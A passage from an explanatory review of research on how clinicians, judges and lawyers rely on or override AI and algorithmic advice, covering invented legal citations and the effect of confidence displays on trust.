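| | Treated: "high" patients | Treated: "low" patients | Rated effectiveness: "high" | Rated effectiveness: "low" | Correct rating |
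|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | 89% | 56% | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2 (118 physicians) | 78% | 37% | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The AI's error in the first experiment was harder to notice than it might seem. The physicians treated more of the "high" patients, so more of them recovered (about 65%, against 48% of the other patients, at the average treatment rates), which made the AI's labels look accurate. A typical physician also left only about three of the 30 "high" patients untreated, and so had very little evidence of what would have happened without the drug. In the second experiment, both types of patient recovered equally often, but the physicians still rated the treatment about 20 points more effective for "high" patients.

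Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification may be reasonable when the disease is unfamiliar and there is no other information. That justifies the first few treatment decisions better than the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The mistakes may not have depended on the advice coming from an AI. In an earlier version of the experiments, members of the public saw a classification that the instructions didn't attribute to an AI, and they made the same mistakes. In the first experiment with physicians, those who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels more closely. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection applies here too, because people may simply believe labels.

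Feedback may help doctors less in practice than it helped participants in the study by Jones and colleagues, who were shown the correct answer. Doctors usually get much less informative feedback. A doctor can't tell from one patient's recovery whether the advice was right, because the patient might have recovered anyway.

### Clinicians who ignore advice, and clinicians who accept what they distrust

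Some clinicians are hard to sway. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice. The dermatologists corrected a wrong answer after correct AI advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%), and kept a right answer despite wrong AI advice in 487 of 569 cases (86%).

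The advice therefore corrected 139 errors and caused 82, and accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. The dermatologists rarely gave in to wrong advice, but they passed up another 1,245 corrections, about fifteen for every error the AI led them into. They may have resisted the advice partly because they had already committed to an answer. They may also have been confident in their own judgment, since they had 15 years of experience on average and those with more experience relied on the AI less.

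Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, found much more acceptance among 59 nurses and 9 physicians. Each read 21 short cases with an AI recommendation, accepted or rejected it, rated their trust, and then learned whether it was correct. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and 84% of the right ones (568 of 680).

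Participants trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than right ones on a seven-point scale, even before anyone told them which were which. But their trust often didn't fall far enough for them to reject the advice. Overall, they accepted 66% of the recommendations when only 48% were right, despite getting feedback after every case and losing points for each mistake. A warning that only makes clinicians a little more sceptical might have just as little effect on what they do.

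These averages don't show that any nurse recognised an error and accepted it anyway. The participants never gave their own diagnosis, and the researchers didn't test whether they could. A nurse who can't diagnose the case has little basis for rejecting a plausible answer, unlike a dermatologist looking at a mole. That difference in expertise probably explains part of the gap between the two studies, and it makes any general figure for how often "clinicians" follow wrong AI advice rather meaningless.

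### When the doctor makes the AI worse

Ignoring good advice does more harm as the AI gets better. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians difficult written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. Sánchez gives the median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The physicians gained almost nothing from access to a system that scored 92% on its own.

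Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have prompted the LLM badly, clung to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't test these explanations. The Pakistani physicians with LLM training gained much more from access, about 27 points, but still scored lower than the LLM alone. We can't tell whether the training caused the larger gain, because both groups in that trial had it and the physicians without an LLM scored much lower than those in Goh's trial.

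GPT-4 is now an old model, and an essay published in JAMA in August 2026 argues, as Medical Economics reports, that within a few years AI alone could give better care than physicians, even those using AI, in at least some parts of medicine. The reasoning is that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together, and that humans who step in to correct its errors will probably make its performance worse. This fits the eardrum experiment, in which the made-up AI was right on 86% of the images and people using it were right on 75%.

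But this holds only when the reviewer is bad at judging when to override the AI, and written cases put the reviewer at a disadvantage because the doctor and the AI get the same information. In a clinic, the doctor may know that the patient has stopped taking a drug or looks much sicker than the notes suggest. She can safely override a superior system when she has important information that it lacks. If she only interprets the same facts differently, she should usually follow the system's advice. Legal risk may discourage both choices since, as Sánchez notes, doctors can face liability for following wrong advice and for rejecting right advice.

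### Evidence from working clinics

Experiments with planted errors show that wrong AI advice can mislead clinicians, but they give little evidence of how much harm this does when errors are rarer. The largest trial Sánchez reviews, the Swedish MASAI trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard readers, and did 44% less reading work. A rise in missed tumours would have led to more cancers surfacing between screening rounds, but these were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76). Some readers may well have overlooked cancers because the AI didn't flag them, but if so, the AI's help with other cancers more than made up for it.

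Routine records are harder to interpret. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, in a hospital system that was introducing an AI tool. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the radiologists might have learned that the flags were usually right, or might have stopped checking them.

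Deciding between them requires knowing how often the tool's flags are right. Suppose 15 in 100 scans show a clot and the tool detects 88% of those. If it also correctly clears 86% of the scans without a clot, only about half of its flags are right, and an 88% acceptance rate is far too high. If it clears 98%, nearly nine in ten flags are right, and that acceptance rate is about right. The 88% detection rate and the 86% are averages from earlier studies of similar software, while the 15 and the 98% are invented. Patient deaths stayed roughly unchanged after the tool arrived, which is mildly reassuring.

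In Kenya, clinicians not fully using good advice seems to have been a bigger problem than wrong advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. Half had AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that reads their notes during the visit and raises a red alert when it detects a potentially harmful mistake. One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home an infant with a heart problem, which a specialist later confirmed.

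An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918 and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. Because so little of the advice was unsafe or inappropriate, most of the unjustified decisions must have involved sound advice.

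AI Consult improved the officers' recorded diagnoses and treatment plans, but it didn't significantly change how patients fared. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients when officers had the tool and 2.0% when they didn't, though after adjustment the estimate slightly favoured the tool. Failures were so rare that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Low uptake may also have weakened the effect. An earlier study in the same clinics, Korom and colleagues' *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The clinics actively encouraged clinicians to use the tool in that study, while in the later trial nobody offered incentives or enforced its use.

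Clinicians can also use a poor system for a long time without anyone realising how poor it is. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can't work out these figures from experience, so she won't know which of the four zones she is in unless someone collects them and tells her.

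Relying on AI may also make doctors worse at working without it. In colonoscopies done without AI, 19 experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after. Differences in patients or seasons may account for some of the drop, since the comparison was not randomised. If the decline is real, these doctors became less able to catch growths that the AI misses.

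## How judges and lawyers use algorithmic advice

Judges often override risk scores, and research on bail suggests that many of these overrides are mistakes. Lawyers are better known for relying too much on AI, because courts keep finding AI-invented citations in their filings. The evidence on the two groups is hard to compare because researchers have followed judges through thousands of ordinary cases, while much of what we know about lawyers comes from cases where a court noticed a problem.

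### What a pretrial risk score contains

The report a bail judge receives combines a prediction with a recommendation. The prediction is based on records of how earlier defendants behaved, and the PSA's nine factors don't include race or gender. The recommendation depends on both the prediction and a policy choice about how much risk to accept. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, its formula can account for a county's resources and tolerance for misconduct, so two counties could give the same person identical scores but different recommendations.

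*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studies a different tool, used in a large mid-Atlantic city. The tool gives each defendant up to 73 points for the risk of missing court and up to 30 for the risk of a new arrest, then groups each total into six levels. It recommends detention for defendants at the highest risk level for a new arrest, who make up about 16% of cases. It recommends release for everyone else, usually with check-ins by phone or in person. It never recommends money bail, although the city's judges set it in about 47% of cases.

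These tools predict better than chance, but not by much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to misbehave than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. A coin flip would get 0.5. Even at 0.73, the tool ranks roughly a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order, so a judge has good reason to consider other facts besides the score if she can tell which ones matter.

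### The trial in Dane County

The Dane County trial covered 1,891 first-arrest cases, and the judge saw the PSA in a randomly chosen half of them. The judge agreed with the recommendation somewhat more often when it was visible, and counts reported by Ben-Michael and colleagues show that decisions shifted towards both kinds of recommendation.

| Recommendation | Judge decided otherwise, PSA hidden | Judge decided otherwise, PSA shown |
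|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

The two shifts offset each other, so the share of defendants who got cash bail barely changed (25.2% without the PSA, 25.6% with it). When the judge saw a recommendation for cash bail, they still rejected it nearly half the time.

To find out whether the PSA made these decisions more accurate, the researchers counted two kinds of error. The first is giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime. The second is requiring cash bail from someone who would have attended court and committed no crime on a signature bond. Nobody can observe this second kind of error directly.

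Random assignment avoids this problem. Suppose each half of the trial contains 1,000 people and the judge sets cash bail for 250 in each. Because people were assigned at random, about the same number in each half would misbehave if given a signature bond. If 120 people with signature bonds misbehave in the half without the PSA and only 100 do in the half with it, then with the PSA the judge must have set cash bail for 20 more people who would have misbehaved and 20 fewer who wouldn't have. The researchers can work out that the judge made 40 fewer errors without knowing what any particular person with cash bail would have done.

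In the real data, showing the PSA changed some decisions but made no statistically significant difference to the error rate, whether the researchers looked at missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. The estimates were fairly precise.

Following every PSA recommendation would have led to many more unnecessary cash bail decisions. The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an older LLM, and its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions. They estimated that the judge should follow the PSA only in extreme cases, where the risk scores are relatively high and the tool has flagged a risk of violence.

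These interim results cover about 40% of the cases in the trial. The same judge decided cases both with and without the PSA, and may have applied habits learned from it to the cases where it was hidden. If so, the trial understates the tool's influence.

### When judges override the algorithm

In the mid-Atlantic city, judges overrode about 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain, much as the Dane County judge did with signature bonds and cash bail. Angelova and colleagues tested whether these overrides improved on the algorithm. A strict judge will usually see less misconduct than a lenient one because she releases fewer people, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who releases 80% of defendants, for example, is compared with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The court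 assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so the researchers could estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

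The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently by using relevant information that it lacked. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, which don't predict misconduct particularly well. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence. The two groups didn't differ in experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

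Differences in the tools and the comparisons may help explain why the judge did better than the algorithm in Dane County while most judges did worse in the other city. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations unchanged, which meant cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with about 25% under the judge. Angelova and colleagues tested an algorithm that ranked defendants by risk and released as many as the judge did. A tool can be good at ranking people by risk and still recommend detaining too many of them. A judge who thinks the recommendations are too harsh might do better to keep the ranking and raise the threshold for detention than to pick exceptions case by case.

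Judges in the mid-Atlantic city also responded to the tool. Their release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Defendants just above and below that score can't differ much in risk, so the judges were responding largely to the recommendation or the risk level printed with it. The drop shows that they relied on an automated cue, but not that they neglected evidence against it.

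### Why judges seem less deferential than people in laboratories

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI advice has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that the available evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance.

The first conclusion depends heavily on the Dane County trial. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which they also cite, found less incarceration where courts used risk tools, with an odds ratio of 0.63. At face value, that would reduce a 50% incarceration rate to about 39%, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Some evidence from Virginia also suggests that the influence of sentencing recommendations declined over time.

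The second conclusion is less certain, because frequent overrides don't rule out over-reliance. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in the advice they gave physicians, but neither bail study did this with judges, so neither measured how often judges accept a recommendation they have good reason to reject. The closest evidence is a study, cited by Angelova and colleagues, in which call workers at a child-maltreatment hotline were more likely to override recommendations that the software had calculated incorrectly.

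Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a laboratory simulation of drone warfare in which participants classified images as civilians or enemy combatants and then received a robot's opinion. The robot's answers were random, but participants reversed their own judgement in most cases when the robot disagreed.

Laboratory studies of criminal risk prediction have also found modest effects, so the laboratory setting alone doesn't explain the difference. In one study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, participants changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7% of cases. The task and the person's experience probably matter more. A bail judge has made the same kind of decision many times and has other advice to draw on. One older study found that judges setting bail relied almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation, in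 which case a score would have little influence. Judges may also consider who will be blamed if a released defendant offends. Albright's research on bail in Kentucky bears on this possibility.

Evidence about risk scores may not carry over to LLMs, which can supply a judge with legal analysis or a draft. In *Judge Dread?*, Suttle (2026) cites research suggesting that 60% of US judges use AI tools in their work. Suttle and Lillis tested how easily LLMs acting as judges could be persuaded. They used appeals on which the real judges had disagreed. They had four LLMs of varying quality write arguments for each side, and randomly varied which LLM argued which side. Over 24,000 trials, the strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on which LLM acted as judge.

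A human judge who reviewed one of these decisions might find no false statement in it. But better advocacy for the other side could have produced the opposite decision, and the judge couldn't tell that from a single draft. Suttle notes that human judges may be just as easy to persuade, since nobody has tested them in the same way.

### How invented citations reach court

An invented citation reaches court when a lawyer finds an LLM's draft plausible and files it without opening the cases it cites. The judge or the other side discovers the error when they look for a case and can't find it.

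Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such errors. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported that it listed 2,334 cases in late November, up from the 1,598 Suttle reported in July. Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. In a separate British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of the entries to self-represented litigants and 18% to lawyers or law firms. The collection also includes suspected cases, so an entry doesn't prove that anyone used AI.

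A public warning doesn't always stop a lawyer from citing nonexistent cases again. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned an attorney who had been told that he had cited a made-up precedent. He promised not to repeat the mistake, but he cited more nonexistent cases at the end of his next sentence.

Specialist legal tools reduce the risk by retrieving documents from a legal database before writing an answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They can still produce errors that are harder to spot. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) discusses *United States v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The cited cases were real, so searching for their names would not have revealed these errors.

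The best-known study of such tools, by Magesh and colleagues in 2024, is already out of date. They put more than 200 legal questions to commercial research products and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 17% of answers and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33%. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by a fictional judge, it returned a real case that someone else had decided. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said its own tests had found a lower rate.

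UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites the range of 17% to 33%, but those figures describe products from spring 2024. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* reports that in July 2025, newer specialist tools answered 78% to 81% of questions accurately, compared with 80% for ChatGPT with web search and 69% for human lawyers. In another trial, 127 law students did legal tasks with or without AI. Those who used a RAG tool introduced about as many hallucinations as those who used no AI and were much more productive.

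### One false citation in thirty

A lawyer can have good reason to trust such a tool in general and still be reckless to file its output unchecked. Suppose a brief contains 30 citations, and each has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. The chance that all 30 are sound is 0.98^30, or about 55%, so the chance of at least one false citation is about 45%. To bring that below 5%, the tool would need an error rate of about one in 600 citations.

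Errors in real briefs probably cluster, because an LLM that is less accurate in some areas of law may get several citations wrong in the same brief. If so, fewer briefs would contain a false citation, but those that do would contain more of them.

Spot checks don't help much when only one of 30 citations is false. A lawyer who checks five at random has a one in six chance of finding it. A lawyer who checks the first 20 has a 33% chance of finding nothing wrong, and may then reasonably begin to feel that checking is a waste of time.

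### Verification drift and the cost of checking

Armin Alimardani calls this kind of gradual loss of caution "verification drift". In LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, he describes a study at the University of Wollongong in which law students used generative AI for an assignment on autonomous vehicles. They had practised checking AI output and received feedback. Of the 72 students in the course, 28 agreed to let him study their work.

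Students rarely invented sources outright, but they often cited real sources for claims that weren't in them. One student wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove up to nine in ten cars from urban areas. The figure in the source applied only to shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city.

Alimardani's explanation is that students start out cautious, then relax as the AI keeps producing fluent, mostly accurate text. The study found that some trained students submitted unchecked errors, but it didn't measure their trust or checking over time, so they might have been just as careless from the beginning. A comparison group writing without AI would also have been useful, since students misread sources on their own too.

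Warnings seem to have limited effects. Scientific American describes a Boston University experiment in which researchers told students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and performs poorly on complex maths. The warning about sources made students significantly more likely to check summaries. The warning about maths made no significant difference, and some students said they trusted ChatGPT's maths or didn't have time to check it.

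Time is a serious obstacle for lawyers too. Alimardani missed several errors on a first reading and had to spend several hours on each assignment comparing its claims with the cited sources. He argues that for some tasks, using AI and checking everything may take longer than traditional research.

Whether this is true depends on what the lawyer has to check. Suppose an LLM saves three hours on a brief with 30 citations. Confirming that the cases exist takes two minutes per case, or an hour in total, so the lawyer still saves two hours. Reading enough of each case to confirm that it supports the argument takes ten minutes per case, or five hours, so the lawyer loses two hours. Software can make the first check very quick, and Hicks describes free tools that compare AI output with real court records. But confirming that a case exists wouldn't have caught the false quotations in *Farris*.

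A careful lawyer working without AI also has to read the cases, so using AI does not add all of those five hours. But in traditional research, a lawyer usually has to read a case to find out whether it is worth citing, while with an AI draft the reading comes at the end, when the brief already looks finished and the reading is easiest to skip.

### Automation bias, negligence or both?

Automation bias is a cause of error, while negligence is a failure to take the care that someone's role requires. Filing an AI-generated citation without checking it is usually both weak automation bias and negligence, since checking citations is part of a lawyer's job.

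In *Farris*, though, the attorney had left his staff to supervise the AI-generated work. The court held that this fell short of his obligations, but he could have failed in the same way with a brief written by a trainee. His staff may have trusted CoCounsel too much, or they may have been careless. Likewise, a lawyer who never checks anybody's citations is negligent, but automation didn't cause the habit. The comparison of source labels suggested for doctors could also separate overtrust in AI from general carelessness among lawyers, if researchers recorded how many of the cited cases each lawyer opens.

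Many of the self-represented litigants in Charlotin's database may show neither automation bias nor professional negligence. They don't have a lawyer's training, and some may not know how to look up a case or that an AI system can invent one. They may therefore be unable to find contrary evidence that a lawyer could find in two minutes.

### What the database can't measure

Charlotin says that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". This is hard to judge without knowing how many filings people prepare with AI. If the 2,334 cases came from 200,000 such filings, more than 1% of those filings led to a court decision about false material. If they came from 20 million, about 0.01% did. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database doesn't try to track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. It also can't include errors that no court noticed.

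Measuring over-reliance would require knowing how many false citations lawyers receive from AI. If five lawyers file an invented case, they could be half of the ten who received one, or 1% of 500. The database would contain the same five filings either way, because a citation that a lawyer deletes before filing never reaches the court.

The trend is also uncertain. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The other 944 of the 2,334 cases are from earlier years. But the database contained only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin must have added more than 200 older cases since then, and the counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

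If the decline is real, the error rate per AI-assisted filing has probably fallen even faster, because more lawyers are using AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

Better AI tools could reduce the number of invented citations that reach court even if lawyers were checking less. Suppose AI systems give lawyers 100 invented citations in one year and 50 in the next, while the share that lawyers miss rises from 40% to 60%. The number that reach court would fall from 40 to 30.

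## What showing the AI's uncertainty does to reliance

A lawyer with 30 citations to check would save a lot of time if the software marked the one that was probably false. A confidence signal, such as a percentage, a coloured label or shading on doubtful words, is meant to do this. It helps only if it marks the answers that are likely to be wrong, and if people check those answers rather than trusting everything a little less.

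### Where an LLM's confidence figure comes from

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The simplest confidence figures come from these probabilities. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) combined the probabilities of the tokens in each word and shaded less probable words in darker red. For example, a word made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 gets √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, so the display shows 40% uncertainty.

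However, this is the probability of a word, not the probability that a claim is true. An LLM stating the time limit for a lawsuit might split its probability between "six" and "6", so either one looks doubtful even if the limit is six years. It might also give "six" a probability of 99% when the limit is three years.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that token probabilities can far exceed a model's accuracy. They used recordings of a game in which a person described puzzle pieces and GPT-4.1, an older LLM, picked them out of a set of 24. The token probabilities for its choices averaged 97%, but only 53% of the choices were right.

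Another method is to ask the LLM how confident it is. When Poelitz and colleagues had GPT-4.1 spread its confidence over all the pieces, it gave its own choices an average of 55%, which is very close to how often they were right. But stated confidence was hardly any better than token probability at separating right choices from wrong ones. Given one of each, stated confidence was higher for the right choice 65% of the time, compared with 64% for token probability.

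Confidence figures can be perfectly calibrated and still not help anyone decide which answers to check, as when a tool that is right 80% of the time prints "80%" beside every answer.

An LLM's stated confidence can also fail to reflect some kinds of difficulty. When the researchers added pieces that looked like the correct one, the error rate of three LLMs rose from 19% to 50%, but their stated uncertainty barely changed. The models usually put most of their confidence in a single piece, even when it was wrong. An LLM choosing between two similar precedents might also put most of its confidence in the wrong one.

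A third method measures agreement. The software asks an LLM the same question several times, or asks several LLMs, and counts how often the answers have the same meaning. If nine out of ten answers name the same disease, the confidence is 90%. This works well for errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but badly when an LLM has learned something false, because it will probably repeat the mistake every time. Using different LLMs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since they learn from much of the same text.

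### What a flag is worth

Suppose an LLM gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and the software flags 25 as doubtful. A professional checks only the flagged answers and corrects every error she finds.

| | Good flags | Random flags |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 25 flagged answers | 15 | 5 |
| Errors left among the 75 unflagged answers | 5 | 15 |
| Chance that an unflagged answer is wrong | 7% | 20% |

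With good flags, she does a quarter of the checking and removes three-quarters of the errors. If the flags are random, 15 errors get through, and they may look safer than before because the software didn't mark them.

Whether flags help also depends on what she would have done without them. If she had checked 50 answers at random, she would have found about ten errors. If the flags lead her to check only the 25 flagged answers, at least ten of those must be wrong for her to find as many.

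Real signals can be much less accurate than the good flags in this example. Poelitz and colleagues tested a rule that flags a choice whenever the LLM's stated uncertainty is above its usual level. Across three LLMs, the rule caught 57% to 68% of the wrong choices, but it also flagged 41% to 48% of the right ones. Even with the best figure from each range, it would flag about 47 of the example's 100 answers and catch about 14 of the 20 errors. Checking 47 answers at random would catch about nine.

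The example also assumes that the professional can correct whatever she checks. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which Poelitz and colleagues review, people were more likely to accept advice when the AI showed high confidence. Their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the cases where its confidence was low. Flagging a difficult scan doesn't help a radiologist much if she finds it difficult too, unless she can ask a colleague or order another test.

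### Lower reliance or better judgement

An uncertainty signal can reduce over-reliance simply by making people reject more advice, both right and wrong. To find out whether it helps them tell right advice from wrong, researchers have to measure how often people reject each.

Poelitz and colleagues did this with 210 adults in the UK, who read exchanges from the puzzle game and decided whether to accept the AI's choice. Different groups saw different versions of the AI's message, some with a hedge (a phrase expressing uncertainty). None of the groups in this table could see the AI's board.

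| Message | Accepted right choices | Accepted wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, and hedges on about half of the wrong choices | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, and hedges wherever the LLM's stated uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |

People who saw only the original message couldn't tell right choices from wrong ones at all. When people also saw the description, they could compare it with the instruction, and they accepted far fewer wrong choices without rejecting more of the right ones.

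Well-placed hedges helped further, but the researchers could place them well only because they knew which choices were wrong. The hedges in the last row are the kind a real tool could produce. Compared with the description alone, they reduced acceptance of wrong choices by about 7 percentage points and of right choices by more than 18 points. On the moves in this experiment, the LLM's stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right choices from wrong ones, so these hedges were close to the random flags in the example above.

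Such hedges do more damage as the AI gets more accurate. Only 36% of the AI's choices in this experiment were right, and at that rate the hedges lower the share of correct decisions slightly, from about 56% to 54%. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 80% of the time, the hedges would lower it from 71% to 58%. This calculation counts every refusal of a right choice as a mistake, which overcounts mistakes a little, because some participants only wanted the AI to explain or verify its choice.

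### Marking doubtful words and steps

A single percentage for a long answer can hide one doubtful dose in a page of otherwise reliable advice. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed displays work better. They gave 192 US adults who didn't work in medicine eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini, a small older LLM. Four of the AI's answers were wrong. Before responding, participants could open links in the AI's answer or search the web.

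One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a bar showing how uncertain the whole answer was. A third group saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each step. The last group saw the red shading on individual words.

The shading increased agreement with the AI, from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about six points both when the AI was right (from 83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (from 52% to 57%). Readers may have taken the lack of red on most words as a sign that those words were reliable. Some participants said the shading showed them where to check, while others called it "visual noise".

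Accuracy was about the same with the shading (64.8%) as without any display (65.7%). This is expected when half of the AI's answers are wrong, because agreeing more often with the wrong answers offsets the benefit of agreeing more often with the right ones. If the AI were right 80% of the time, the same shift would raise accuracy by three or four points, but only because people would agree with all its answers more often, without getting better at noticing errors.

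The diagram didn't change how often people agreed with the AI, but it did reduce outside checking. Participants who saw it opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without a display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere, which would be a poor substitute because the answer and the percentages came from the same LLM. However, the organised layout may explain the drop instead of the percentages. Only this group saw the arguments laid out that way, and that alone could have made the answer look well researched.

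The bar for the whole answer slightly lowered people's confidence in their own decisions without making a significant difference to their agreement or checking.

These results show how lay people respond to the kind of figures current LLMs readily produce. The researchers deliberately didn't calibrate the figures, and calibrated ones might have helped more. Checking also had limited value for people without medical training. One participant reported carefully verifying answers through web searches and being very confident in them, but got only half of them right.

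### What "85% confident" means to users

People may also disagree about what a confidence figure measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Some thought the percentage was the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked. Several switched between meanings during their interview.

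How a lawyer interprets a confidence label can affect how she checks the work. Suppose a 20-sentence legal memo is labeled "85% confident". If she takes this as the chance that the conclusion is right, she might accept the conclusion for a minor question. If she takes it as the share of sentences that are accurate, she should look for about three false ones. If she thinks it means the software has already verified the memo, she will see no reason to check it.

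Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users. Of these, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, and 77% thought so for legal advice. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked its answers. They more often looked for information elsewhere online or reviewed the sources it gave.

In an experiment with 5,151 US adults, each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were right and others were wrong, and most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as "85%" or "30%". Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62, a small difference given how far apart the labels were. The labels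 couldn't have helped people spot errors, because the researchers assigned them regardless of whether the answer was right.

Participants then learned whether the chatbot had been right. After that, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust, which rose if the answer was correct and fell sharply if it was wrong. This is unsurprising, since a confidence label adds little once the reader knows the answer. But the result is not very reassuring for doctors and judges, who rarely get such clear feedback.

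The level of confidence still mattered somewhat. Trust fell most when a high-confidence answer turned out to be wrong, perhaps partly because trust had started higher. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that chatbots err on the side of showing too little confidence. That might protect the chatbot's reputation, but as the puzzle experiment showed, misplaced doubt can also lead people to reject good advice.

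The participants were lay people, like Villavicencio's. The wrong answer about the drug labetalol gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. A pharmacist would probably notice the mistake with or without a confidence label. Participants rated a screenshot and didn't have to act on it, so the experiment measured trust, not reliance.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

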